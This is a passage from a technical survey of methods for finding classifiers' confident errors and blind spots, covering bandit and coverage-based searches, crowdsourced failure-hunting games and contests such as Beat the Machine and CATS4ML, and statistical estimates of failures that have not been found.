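They set τ at 0.65, a low threshold for a "confident" prediction when there are only two classes and a coin toss would score 0.5. The budget was 20% of the inputs in the pool, which is practical for 1,000 predictions but not for a million.

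To test whether the partitions concentrated the errors, the researchers calculated the entropy of the errors' distribution across them. Entropy is highest when the errors are spread evenly and zero when they are all in one partition. It was 32% to 37% lower than when the researchers shuffled the inputs among partitions of the same sizes. With four partitions, for example, an even spread has an entropy of 2 bits. If one partition holds 70% of the errors and the others 10% each, the entropy is 1.36 bits, or 32% lower. The errors were therefore clearly clustered, but far from all in one partition. Some clustering was to be expected, because the researchers had made gaps in most of the datasets by removing whole groups of similar inputs.

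The full method had lower regret than random sampling, checking the least confident predictions first, or checking the inputs least like the training data. On the photographs, one partition consisted of white chihuahuas, another of white cats and a third of brown dogs. UUB soon moved away from the white cats, which had appeared in the model's training data, and kept checking the dogs until no chihuahuas were left.

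Finding errors is much easier with an oracle that is always right. If 5% of the confident predictions are wrong and crowd workers mislabel 10% of the photographs, about two in three of the errors they report will be false, and a bandit algorithm would respond to false reports in the same way as real ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest collecting several labels for each input, but they did not test this.

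Dong, Zhang and Demartini, in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2020), simulated such annotator mistakes on the photographs of cats and dogs. Their method groups the images with a second network and first checks those on which the grouping and the classifier disagree. It then trains the second network on the answers and looks for new disagreements. When the simulated annotator was wrong 30% of the time, this method found about 320 errors, while the coverage search described below found fewer than 200. Using several annotators per image reduced the number of errors found, because the same budget covered only a third as many images.

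The second network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of cats and dogs, so part of its advantage may come from that earlier training on the same classes. The simulated mistakes were also random and equally likely on every image. Real workers make more mistakes on difficult images, which may be the same images the model gets wrong.

### Rewarding variety

UUB's utility is the number of errors found minus the cost of finding them. Bansal and Weld have three objections to this. A near-copy of a known error counts as much as the first sign of a new problem. Five errors packed closely together count as much as five that show how far a blind spot extends. A one-off error counts as much as one in a region where the model will receive many inputs. A bandit algorithm makes these problems worse because it is rewarded for staying in a partition where it has found many errors.

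They propose to reward coverage instead. Let S be the set of errors found so far. The utility is

U = Σₓ cₓ × max over q in S of sim(x, q)

The sum runs over all inputs in the pool, cₓ is the model's confidence on input x, and sim(x, q) is close to 1 if x is very similar to the known error q and falls towards 0 with distance. The more an input resembles the nearest known error, the more it counts as explained.

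Take a model with two blind spots, one containing 40 inputs and the other 10, all with a confidence of 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that one find fully explains its own blind spot and nothing else. There is money for two finds:

| Where the two finds are | Utility by counting | Utility by coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the large blind spot | 2 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 |
| One in each | 2 | 0.9 × 50 = 45 |
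| Both in the small blind spot | 2 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

Counting gives all three outcomes the same score. Coverage scores one find in each blind spot highest, followed by two finds in the larger blind spot, then two in the smaller. The real similarity function falls off gradually, so two finds at opposite ends of a blind spot would also score higher than two side by side.

Finding the set of inputs with the best coverage is intractable, even for someone who knows where all the errors are. But greedy selection suits the problem because coverage has diminishing returns. A new find never adds more to a set of finds than it would have added to part of that set. A greedy algorithm that knows the errors and always takes the one that adds the most coverage is therefore guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

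The guarantee does not hold in a real search, where the errors are not known in advance. Bansal and Weld's algorithm multiplies the coverage an input would add by the estimated probability that the model is wrong about it. The first estimate comes from the model's confidence, and the algorithm then updates it for each cluster of similar inputs. For example, if a cluster's first estimate is 0.2 and counts as much as five checks, and three of the next five checks find errors, the new estimate is (5 × 0.2 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.4.

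Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets, with the bias in the photographs now being a lack of black cats in training. They compared their search with UUB and with an upper bound, the greedy algorithm that knows all the errors:

| Data | Gain in coverage over UUB | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
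| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

Bansal and Weld's method reached an average of 60.9% of the bound, which they describe as coming "within 60.9%" of it.

The comparison put UUB at a disadvantage, because UUB is not designed to maximise coverage. Bansal and Weld also gave it a simpler clustering method, which Lakkaraju and colleagues had found to concentrate errors less well than their own partitions. But Bansal and Weld improved UUB's results by letting it choose the most promising input within a cluster instead of a random one. The only crowd workers in the study rated how black the animals were, so that the researchers could remove the black cats from the training data.

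The objections to counting are convincing whatever the result of the comparison, but the coverage score may not measure variety as a developer would understand it. Bansal and Weld calculated the similarity of photographs from raw pixels, so two photographs of black cats could count as quite different errors if the cats were in different corners of the frame. They also did not test whether developers learn more from the errors their method finds.

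Nguyen and Nguyen (2023), in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, look for patterns of errors more directly. In each round, their algorithm sends a team of annotators a batch of inputs, picked at random but with very similar inputs unlikely to appear together. The algorithm balances searching for new patterns against confirming suspected ones.

### Errors that a calibrated model should make

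Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to both earlier methods. A well-calibrated model should make about 100 errors in 1,000 predictions at 0.9 confidence, so someone who finds those errors has learned only that the confidence scores are right. The model would also be wrong on 35% of predictions at 0.65 confidence, the threshold used in these studies. They therefore want to find places where errors are more common than the scores imply.

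Their utility borrows from the problem of where to build warehouses, in which each site brings a reward and every customer should have one nearby:

W = Σ over q in S of log(1 / (1 − c_q)) − (average distance from each input to the nearest error found)

The reward for finding an error rises with the model's confidence in it. If the model is calibrated, a searcher needs on average about ten checks to find an error at a confidence of 0.9, and about a hundred at 0.99. The reward is the natural logarithm of this number, which is 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. The logarithm keeps the search from using all its checks on extremely rare errors. The second part of the formula penalises finding errors that are bunched together.

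To choose the next input, the algorithm estimates the probability that each prediction is wrong, using a logistic regression on the features and confidence scores of the inputs checked so far. If the model is calibrated, the expected reward from checking a prediction with confidence c is (1 − c) × log(1 / (1 − c)), which is 0.37 at a confidence of 0.65 and 0.23 at 0.9. The algorithm therefore tends to favor less confident predictions unless it finds more errors at high confidence than the scores imply. If 20% of predictions at a confidence of 0.95 are wrong, the expected reward there rises to 0.60.

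Maurer and Bennette compared the methods by a standardised discovery ratio:

ratio = (errors found) / Σ (1 − c) over all the inputs checked

If someone checks 100 predictions with scores of 0.9, the scores imply 10 errors, so finding 15 gives a ratio of 15/10 = 1.5. A ratio near 1 means that the search found about as many errors as the scores implied. The researchers ran each search on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs, with 100 checks per run. On the two sets of sentences about films, where overconfidence was greatest just above the threshold, all the methods had similar ratios. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where the models were most overconfident at higher scores, the new method usually had the highest ratio. Its median ratio for the photographs was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of UUB.

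Maurer and Bennette also found that checking the least confident predictions first achieved more coverage than the coverage search on all four datasets, whereas Bansal and Weld had found the opposite. Maurer and Bennette's explanation is that low-confidence errors are easier to find, and that the coverage formula weights an error by the model's confidence on the inputs around it. An error that barely passes the threshold can therefore earn a high reward if the model is confident about nearby inputs. However, checking the least confident predictions first also did slightly better than Maurer and Bennette's own search, by their own utility measure, on one of the sets of sentences.

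A calibrated model can still have defects that a developer would want to know about, although the calibration objection is right about counts of errors. Suppose a model labels 1,000 photographs "van" with 0.9 confidence, and 100 of them were taken in the rain. If 80 of the rainy photographs and 20 of the other 900 are really ambulances, there are 100 errors in all, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Yet it is wrong about four in five of the rainy photographs and only about one in 45 of the others.

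In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) call the damage from such hidden differences grouping loss and show that it occurs in real networks. They divided inputs with the same confidence score into regions and compared the accuracy in each. Most of the 15 image networks they tested had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ordinary objects. Recalibrating the scores did not remove it, and one recalibrated network was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a language model that sorted questions by topic had it only on topics it had not been trained on. Their estimate is a lower bound, so they may have missed some differences. Still, the pattern suggests that good average calibration is least reassuring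 on data unlike the model's training data, which is the situation these searches are meant for.

Maurer and Bennette's ratio can detect such a group if the search checks it. Checking the 100 rainy photographs would find 80 errors where 10 are expected from the scores, a ratio of 8, whereas checking all 1,000 photographs would give a ratio of 1. Their objection is therefore best read as advice to compare errors with the expected rate within each group. The search again depends on features that can separate rainy photographs from dry ones.

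*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) looks for overconfidence another way, by measuring how much an image has to change before the classifier gives it a different label. A high-confidence prediction is suspect if a small change is enough. This search had the highest discovery ratios of the methods compared, and the errors it found were about as spread out as those found by the other methods. It found errors less often as the number of queries grew, probably because it had checked the most suspicious images first. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) extends the measure to other kinds of data.

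### Finding errors and retraining

The searches by Lakkaraju, Bansal, Maurer and their colleagues do not change the model. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021), Han, Dong and Demartini instead retrain the model on what the search finds, then search again. They trained a classifier on 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains, and tested it on photographs that also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. The classifier had no label for the new classes, so it labelled one aeroplane a bird with a confidence of 0.999.

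Their method compares how people and the model see each photograph:

1. The model's features give a list of the other photographs most similar to it.
2. Descriptions written by people give a second list. A program extracts the nouns from five captions, merges synonyms and compares the photographs by their nouns.
3. If the two lists differ a great deal and the model's confidence is at least 0.65, the prediction is suspect.
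4. The 100 most suspect photographs join the training data, and the model learns from the larger set.

People contributed only the captions, which Mechanical Turk workers had written earlier for MS COCO, a public collection of photographs. No worker saw a prediction or answered a request from the algorithm. For the new training labels, a program took the noun that the five workers had used most often in their captions. This is still more realistic than a perfect oracle, because the captions contain the omissions and odd word choices of real people. But the method needs captions for every photograph it searches, including those it never selects, so paying for them would be expensive.

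Han and colleagues tried two versions. Pick3 adds only photographs of the three missing classes, and Pick6 adds suspect photographs of any class. Accuracy started at 46% because half the test photographs belonged to the missing classes, which the model could not predict. It reached 83% by the fifth round with Pick3 and 82% by the tenth with Pick6, then levelled off. About 100 to 200 photographs of each missing class were enough. Pick3 is less realistic because its user has to know which classes are missing, which is usually what the search is meant to find.

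The added photographs improved accuracy, but this does not show that the algorithm chose them well. In the first round, 55 of the 100 photographs that Pick6 selected came from the missing classes. Those classes made up 51% of the test photographs, so a random selection would have contained almost as many. Han and colleagues compared their method with UUB and the coverage search but do not report a comparison with random selection.

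Pick6 found more errors than either of the two. But when the researchers retrained the model on each method's selection, the coverage search's selections of up to 500 photographs improved the model more, because they contained a more even mix of the missing classes. This supports Bansal and Weld's case for variety with a measure that does not depend on their formula.

Retraining also lowered the model's confidence in the errors it still made on the missing classes. At first, its average confidence in these errors was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for errors on the classes it knew. The first figure dropped significantly within two rounds of retraining. The unknown unknowns that remained had become known unknowns, because the lower confidence gave some warning of them. However, errors on the three original classes rose from 2.8% of all predictions to 5.6% after nine rounds of Pick3. *Illuminating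 Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* reports a similar change in confidence for the text model BERT, regardless of how the researchers retrained it. The drop in confidence may therefore be due more to retraining in general than to any particular search method.

### Searches for the failures of language models

By 2026, researchers were applying the same ideas to language models that act as agents. Such a model may fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so one check per case is not enough. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, used 70 scenarios in which an airline's automated agent handles bookings, changes and payments. They weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for an irreversible action.

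Their bandit starts with an estimate of how likely each scenario is to fail, based on features such as whether it involves a payment, and revises the estimate after each run. They tested it on 824 recorded runs of an agent built on GPT-4o. A comparison with reference answers determined which runs had failed, so no people took part. With a budget of 50 runs, the bandit reached 86% of the highest possible total, compared with 25% for spreading the runs evenly.

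A simple rule that multiplies a scenario's impact by its failure rate so far achieved most of this gain, reaching 82% with 50 runs. With 100 runs it was slightly ahead of the more sophisticated bandit, 81% to 80%, but with 300 runs it was well behind, 83% to 90%.

Bansal and Weld's first objection also applies here, because the total counts every failure, even if the agent has already failed in the same scenario. There were about 12 recorded runs per scenario, so a search could do very well on a budget of 50 by repeatedly running four or five scenarios that nearly always fail, which would reveal little about what kinds of failure there are. *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead uses a fixed number of test questions to look for diverse, recurring types of failure, and an automatic verifier judges the answers.

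*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) deals with prompts that have not failed yet. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 5% of the time, there is an 86% chance that three test runs will all look fine. Running every prompt many more times takes a lot of compute, so the method uses information in the prompts to predict which apparently safe ones should be run again. On AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests, this found more hidden failures with the same amount of testing.

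All the searches in this section choose from a pool of cases already collected. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding groups of errors in image recognition, acknowledges that statistical analysis may miss failures that are rare in the evaluation data, and calls for closer integration with human reasoning. If all 5,000 photographs of vehicles were taken on dry days, no algorithm can pick one that shows what happens in the rain. Someone has to think of rain and find a photograph of it, which is closer to what Attenberg and colleagues paid people to do on the open web.

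## Paying people to make a model fail

A person who goes looking for failures can search the whole web instead of a fixed pool of cases. Attenberg and colleagues show why this matters for rare errors with the example of a hypothetical firm that uses a filter to keep advertisements off pages containing hate speech. Suppose that 0.1% of web pages are hateful, and that the filter labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless pages correctly. Then 20,000 random pages include about 20 hateful ones, and the filter misses one of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless pages. Someone checking pages at random would therefore have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the filter missed.

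The firm will also probably never know when the filter misses a hateful page, unlike a bank, which usually gets a complaint from the cardholder when its system misses a fraudulent payment.

### How the rules of Beat the Machine changed

In Attenberg and colleagues' game, Mechanical Turk workers submitted the addresses of web pages that they thought the filter would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses, and up to 50 cents for each page that the filter had misjudged. Judges whom the researchers trusted read the pages and decided whether the filter had misjudged them. They were freelancers from the marketplace oDesk or, in the experiments, student interns.

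In the first version, players waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a decision, without knowing whether they were playing well. So the researchers had the filter classify each page immediately and showed the player the result. A player who disagreed with it could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into money once the judges confirmed the error.

This led to two new problems. Players mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged as hateful, because those were much easier to find. In the example above, such pages outnumber missed hateful pages by about 1,000 to one, but the firm cares far more about the missed pages. Some players also submitted random pages and claimed every time that the filter was wrong.

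The researchers then split the job into two tasks. In one, players looked only for offensive pages that the filter labelled harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it labelled offensive. In the task for missed hate speech, the system could immediately reject any page that the filter clearly labelled hateful, which stopped players from claiming that such pages were harmless. Players could still submit a harmless page and call it hateful, so the game still needed judges.

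The last change tied the bonus to the filter's confidence. Players earned the full 50 cents for a hateful page that the filter labelled harmless with 100% confidence, and less for one it labelled harmless with 75% confidence. They also earned a small bonus for pages that the filter classified correctly but without much confidence, such as a hateful page to which it gave a 60% chance of being hateful.

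### What the players found

The researchers ran the game against two filters, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared the results with a standard quality check, a random sample of pages spread evenly over the filter's confidence scores. The hate-speech filter had mislabelled 27% of the pages that players submitted, compared with 9% of the sampled pages. For the adult-content filter, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the filter had labelled the page harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the sample had scores close to the point where the filter switches from one label to the other.

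None of these percentages is the filter's error rate. The quality check deliberately includes more doubtful cases than a plain random sample would. Players saw the filter's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so a player could try 100 pages and submit only the three that the filter got wrong. All three submissions would be errors, although the filter was right about the other 97 pages. Attenberg and colleagues don't report how many pages players tried but didn't submit. The 27% figure could also understate players' success, because the game paid a little for correct but uncertain predictions, and pages submitted for that bonus count as non-errors.

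The percentages are not a fair comparison of costs either. Suppose each judgement costs one cent. The quality check needs about 11 judgements, or 11 cents, to find an error in the hate-speech filter. The game needs about four judgements per error, but it also pays bonuses. If a quarter of the errors earned the full 50 cents, those bonuses alone would add an average of 12.5 cents per error, bringing the total to more than 16 cents. The game therefore probably cost more per error than the quality check. For finding missed hateful pages, it was probably much cheaper than plain random checking, which would cost about $200 per page found at one cent per judgement. The firm saved money partly by paying players almost nothing for unsuccessful searches.

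Attenberg and colleagues also wanted to know whether the players had found isolated oddities or whole groups of failures. They trained a new classifier on only the errors the players had found, to separate the offensive pages the filter had missed from the harmless pages it had flagged. The classifier did well on errors it had not seen in training. They concluded that the errors were systematic, since a classifier could not learn much from unrelated errors. A classifier trained on the sampled pages did less well, and neither classifier worked well on errors from the other source, which suggests that the game and the quality check had found different kinds of error.

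A new classifier can get every page right in this test by learning to reverse the filter's answers, because the collection contains only pages the filter got wrong. Reversal is also easier to learn from confident errors than from near misses. But reversal can't fully explain the result, because a reversed filter would have done well on both sets of errors. Players may also have gone back to kinds of page that had already earned them money, which would make the collected errors more alike than the filter's errors in general. Measuring the filter's error rate on new pages of each kind would be a more convincing test.

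### Giving workers a rule to contradict

Players of Beat the Machine had to guess what might confuse the filter. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, give workers a hint. Their method approximates the model's confident predictions with short rules about which words are present or absent. For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a rule might be:

"best" is present AND "bad" is absent → positive

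A worker sees a real review that fits the rule and that the model confidently labelled positive. There are three possible responses:

1. If the review is really negative, the worker reports it as an error.
2. If it is positive, the worker rewrites it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule.
3. If the worker can't think of a way to do this, the worker rejects the task.

For example, a worker could write, "The best thing about this film is that it ends." The sentence contains "best", doesn't contain "bad" and is clearly negative. The researchers then run the model on it. If the model labels it positive with high confidence, the worker has produced a confident error.

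A bandit algorithm chooses which rule to show next. For each rule, it keeps a probability distribution over how often the rule leads to an error. It draws a random value from each distribution and favours rules with high draws. A rule that has worked in 3 of 4 attempts has a wide distribution, so its draws vary more than those of a rule that has worked in 30 of 60 attempts, which are nearly always close to 0.5. Rarely tried rules are therefore still shown sometimes.

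Vandenhof and Law tested the method with workers on Mechanical Turk and three collections of text. In each, they removed a cluster of training examples so that the model would have a blind spot. They scored each method by the number of confident errors it found, minus the cost of the workers' actions, and compared theirs with UUB, the search algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues:

| Text | Number of texts | Gain over UUB |
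|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 67.5% |
| Amazon food reviews | 500,000 | 32.1% |
| Text messages, spam or not | 5,000 | 68.5% |

Some advantage over UUB is unsurprising, because workers can rewrite a correctly classified review so that the model misclassifies it, while UUB can only pick errors from the existing texts. The size of the gain also depends on the costs the researchers assigned to labelling and rewriting.

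In one further variant, workers had no rule to satisfy, and they did much worse on the food reviews and text messages. The rules made little difference on the film reviews, probably because they described the model badly there (their precision was only 60.7%). A second variant chose rules at random instead of with the bandit and worked about as well.

The models in these tests were logistic regressions that used only which words a text contained, not their order. A rule about two words can describe such a model fairly well. It would describe a modern language model much less well, because that model's response to a word like "best" depends on the rest of the sentence. The method also assumes that workers know the true label of what they write, so a worker with an odd sense of humour could mislabel a text and make a correct prediction count as an error. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown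 Unknowns of Predictive Models* presents the same method at greater length.

Counterexamples written by crowd workers prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. For example, reviewers may rarely joke that the best thing about a film is its ending. To find out, a developer would have to search real reviews for sarcastic uses of "best" and count the model's errors on them.

### From single errors to patterns

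*Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020) extends Beat the Machine in this direction. As Han and colleagues describe it, people first look for patterns in a model's confident errors, and the researchers then use those patterns to train a second classifier that looks for more errors. Cabrera and colleagues call this an expansion classifier because it searches a large set of unlabelled cases to expand a small set of errors that people have labelled.

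Suppose players find five hateful pages the filter missed, and a worker notices that all five use the name of a fruit as a code word for an ethnic group. The second classifier can then search millions of pages for similar uses of the word. This leaves people to spot the second meaning of an innocent word, which they are good at, and a program to read far more pages than they could.

A pattern also lets the firm estimate an error rate, which it can't do from a collection of errors alone. If 2,000 pages fit the pattern, the firm can pick 100 of them at random and have judges read them. If 60 are hateful pages that the filter labelled harmless, then roughly 60% of the pages that fit the pattern are errors, give or take about ten percentage points. This rate applies only to pages that fit the pattern, so the firm still doesn't know how many hateful pages use other code words.

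The approach can only expand on errors that somebody has already found, for instance by playing Beat the Machine. Cabrera and colleagues add that some similar errors may be hard for the expansion classifier to find. For example, if it learns the name of the fruit, it may miss pages that use a picture instead. Han and colleagues expect the method to work less well for complex photographs, because people find it harder to define patterns in them.

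Han and colleagues also doubted that workers could produce images that made a model fail. A film review is easy to rewrite, but in 2021 a worker who wanted a picture of an unmarked ambulance in heavy rain had to find one or take it. Image generators have since made this much easier. However, a model might fail on a generated picture because of some flaw in the picture, so a failure on one is weaker evidence than a failure on a photograph.

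### A contest to find misleading photographs

Participants in CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) searched a large public collection of images, so they didn't have to produce their own. Google researchers ran it as an open contest for researchers and developers until 30 April 2021. They selected 1.3 million photographs from the Open Images dataset and 23 labels, including "bird", "muffin", "athlete" and "funeral". Software had produced most of the dataset's labels, and people had checked only a small part of them.

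In *CATS4ML*, Aroyo, Paritosh and colleagues (2021) asked entrants to submit photographs, each paired with a label. They advised entrants to search the dataset's website for a label such as "muffin" and look for pictures that might not show one. An entrant scored when human raters disagreed with the average answer of several models. One photograph could score twice. For example, if the models labelled a bagel as a doughnut and not as a bagel, it counted as a false alarm for "doughnut" and a miss for "bagel". A public leaderboard showed the scores, and entrants could keep submitting until the contest closed.

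Parrish, Hao and colleagues analysed the results in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (2024). Only ten people had submitted pairs, but together they had sent in more than 14,000. Removing invalid and duplicate entries left 10,668 pairs to check.

Nineteen paid raters judged each pair: seven from the United States, seven from India and five from Canada. The researchers also ran the photographs through six image models that Google had developed between 2015 and 2022. If any model disagreed with most raters, or if the raters disagreed strongly among themselves, the pair went to a second group of 14 raters, who saw a model's answer, decided whether it was right and, if not, chose a reason from a list. The two groups made more than 300,000 judgements, or about 29 per submission. A firm that only wanted to confirm errors would need far fewer, but the researchers also wanted to study why people disagree.

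A pair counted as clear if at least 66% of raters gave the same answer, yes or no. By this standard, 6,564 pairs were clear. At least one of the six models was wrong on 73% of them, and all six were wrong on 710, or 10.8%. The problem with these percentages, as with those from Beat the Machine, is that entrants chose pictures they expected the models to get wrong.

The contest was supposed to find confident errors, but Parrish and colleagues count any disagreement between a model and the human consensus, and don't report how confident the models were. A photograph that fooled all six models may therefore be a confident error for some and a near miss for others. All six were also variants of the same network design, so they probably share weaknesses that a different kind of model might not have.

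The raters could give more than one reason for an error. The researchers counted a reason if at least a quarter of the raters chose it, which means 4 out of 14:

| Reason for the error | All 4,671 clear errors rated | The 710 that fooled all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual example of the thing | 38% | 33% |
| Misleading background | 28% | 30% |
| Looks like something else | 23% | 55% |
| Some other reason | 22% | 18% |
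| Ambiguous meaning of the label | 3% | 4% |
| Artistic depiction | 1% | 2% |
| Poor image quality | 1% | 1% |
| Thing shown without its usual context | under 1% | 0% |

Parrish and colleagues write that visual similarity, such as a bat that looks like a bird, was the most frequent reason. That is true of the photographs that fooled every model, but unusual examples were more common among all the errors. Raters guessed the reasons by looking at a photograph and an answer. Nobody checked, for example, whether a model would change its answer if the background were different.

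The mix of errors also depends on what ten people chose to look for. A quarter of the pairs were for "bird". For "chopsticks", the raters said no to 702 of 877 pairs and yes to 108, so entrants had mostly looked for things that the models mistook for chopsticks. For "smile", the raters said yes to 721 of 1,035 pairs and no to 53, so entrants had mostly looked for smiles that the models missed. The models could still often miss chopsticks or detect smiles that aren't there.

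### When people don't agree that it is an error

The other 4,104 pairs, or 38.5%, were ambiguous. The raters could not agree whether the label applied, or too many of them were unsure. Some labels were much worse than others:

| Label | Pairs | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 215 | 87% |
| Bird | 2,781 | 52% |
| Canoe | 933 | 41% |
| Muffin | 539 | 17% |
| Chopsticks | 877 | 8% |

People understandably disagree about whether a picture shows a coach, since a man shouting beside a football pitch might be a coach or somebody's father. More surprisingly, they also disagree about birds. The difficult pictures included a painting of a bird, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. 92% of American raters said that one drawing showed a bird, while 86% of Indian raters were unsure.

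People who hunt for a model's errors are likely to collect many pictures that have no right answer. An ordinary photograph of a sparrow is no use to an entrant, because models find it as easy to label as people do. As the thing in a photograph becomes less typical, models find it harder to label, and people also start to disagree about it. Attenberg and colleagues had avoided this problem by assuming that nobody would dispute the true label of a page once they knew it, although labels for hate speech seem at least as open to dispute as labels for birds.

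About 36% of the pairs also changed category when a second group of raters judged them. Nearly all of these moved into or out of the ambiguous category, and only 15 of 8,326 pairs changed from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. Parrish and colleagues attribute the changes to the wording of the task, because they asked the first group whether the label applied and the second whether the machine was right. The wording probably played a part, but the second task also used different people, none of them from Canada. A pair close to the 66% line could also have changed category by chance. Asking two similar groups the same question would show how much of the change is due to the wording.

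Developers should separate the ambiguous cases before counting errors. If a model labels a roast chicken as a bird, the developer should probably decide what the label means before trying to fix the model. Ambiguous cases are still useful because they show where the instructions to annotators are incomplete.

Other organisers can still run this kind of contest on Codabench, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where they can fix a set of algorithms and have participants compete by submitting data. Researchers can also collect failures without a contest, as Kelly and colleagues did for *Humanity's First Exam*. Its questions were selected in a similar way, so a model's score doesn't show how often the model fails on the questions people usually ask.

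### Estimating what nobody found

Suppose a firm checks 1,000 random predictions and finds no errors. It can't conclude that there are none, but it can work out how common they might be. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm can look for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

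Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 checks, the upper bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the firm would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no errors.

An upper bound of 0.3% may not be reassuring. In the hate-speech example, missed hateful pages make up 0.1% × 5% = 0.005% of all pages. A random sample of 1,000 pages would include none of them about 95% of the time. To show that the rate was no higher than 0.005%, the firm would have to check 60,000 random pages and find no missed hateful pages. The same difficulty led Attenberg and colleagues to pay people to look for a model's failures.

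The rule of three does not apply to a hunt, because the hunters choose what to try. If players try 1,000 pages and the filter gets them all right, the filter may be very good, or the players may all have searched for well-known slurs and not thought of code words. A failed search by skilled players is probably better evidence than 1,000 random checks, but it is hard to measure how much better. The firm could get some idea by giving the filter several known blind spots, as in the planted-bias experiments, and counting how many the players find. If they found only two out of ten, the firm would have little reason to trust them to find the filter's other blind spots.

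When a hunt does produce failures, the Good–Turing estimate can help to decide whether to continue. It uses the number of types of failure that have turned up exactly once:

chance that the next report is a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (total number of reports)

If players have submitted 200 reports, and 30 types of failure appear in only one report each, the estimated chance that the next report will describe a new type is 30/200, or 15%. This is because if a randomly picked report had arrived last, it would have been new only if no other report described the same type of failure, which is true of 30 of the 200 reports.

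The estimate applies only if the next report comes from the same kind of hunters, with the same payments and the same model. It doesn't predict what ordinary users will run into. It also doesn't show how many types are still to be found, because the 15% could come from five fairly common types or from thousands of rare ones. A new type might also be far more harmful than any of the 200 failures already reported.

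Payment can distort the estimate too. Suppose one player discovers that the filter always misses a certain code word, and earns easy money by submitting 100 more pages that contain it. There are now 300 reports and still 30 types seen once, so the estimate falls from 15% to 10%. The hunt looks more complete even though nobody has searched anywhere new. Counting each type only once per player would reduce this problem, and so would paying more for new types of failure than for repeats.

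The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide failures into types. The CATS4ML raters had a short list of reasons, and each of the seven named ones appeared many times. The formula would give a zero chance of a new type, even though more than 1,000 errors had some other reason. If the researchers had treated roast chickens, team mascots and bird skeletons as separate types, many types would have appeared only once and the estimate would have been higher. Researchers would therefore need to decide what counts as a type before looking at the reports.

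## Reports from users and crowd inspections of systems and datasets

Players of Beat the Machine earned a bonus for each error they found, which gave them a reason to look for the easiest ones. Researchers have also paid people to inspect a system's ordinary output or its training data, with pay that doesn't depend on how many errors they find. Some researchers asked which part of the system went wrong, and others asked what about an input seemed to have caused the error.

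### Correcting one component at a time

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs, for example to describe them to people with impaired vision. It has three components:

1. The Visual Detector lists words for the contents of the photograph, with a score for each.
2. The Language Model turns the words into 500 likely captions, without access to the photograph.
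3. The Caption Reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best one.

When an image caption is wrong, it is often hard to tell which component caused the error. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence anyway.

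The researchers therefore had Mechanical Turk workers correct the output of each component. Workers added and removed words on the detector's list, marked captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, ran the remaining components as usual and had workers rate the new captions. This let them estimate how much a better component would help before building it.

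They tested 1,000 photographs from MS COCO:

| What workers corrected | Satisfactory captions | Cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | $450 |
| Language Model | 59.3% | $900 |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | $1,600 |

Correcting the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had assumed would help most. At prices from the run with all three corrections, each additional satisfactory caption cost about $60 when correcting the language model and about $1.60 when correcting the reranker.

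The comparison favours the reranker, though. Correcting it is almost the same task as the final evaluation, because some workers pick the caption they like best and others then say whether they like it. Corrections to the detector still pass through two faulty components. The 73.6% is also an upper limit for this list of ten captions, since a real reranker is unlikely to choose as well as people do. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to simulate a more realistic improvement.

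Some corrections made the captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers correctly removed the word "computer" from the list. The language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so the new caption mentioned a person instead. Correcting the detector's verbs lowered the share of satisfactory captions slightly, to 57.1%, partly because the language model produced phrases such as "a woman holding an office". A developer who improved only the detection of verbs might therefore see no benefit, even from a much better detector.

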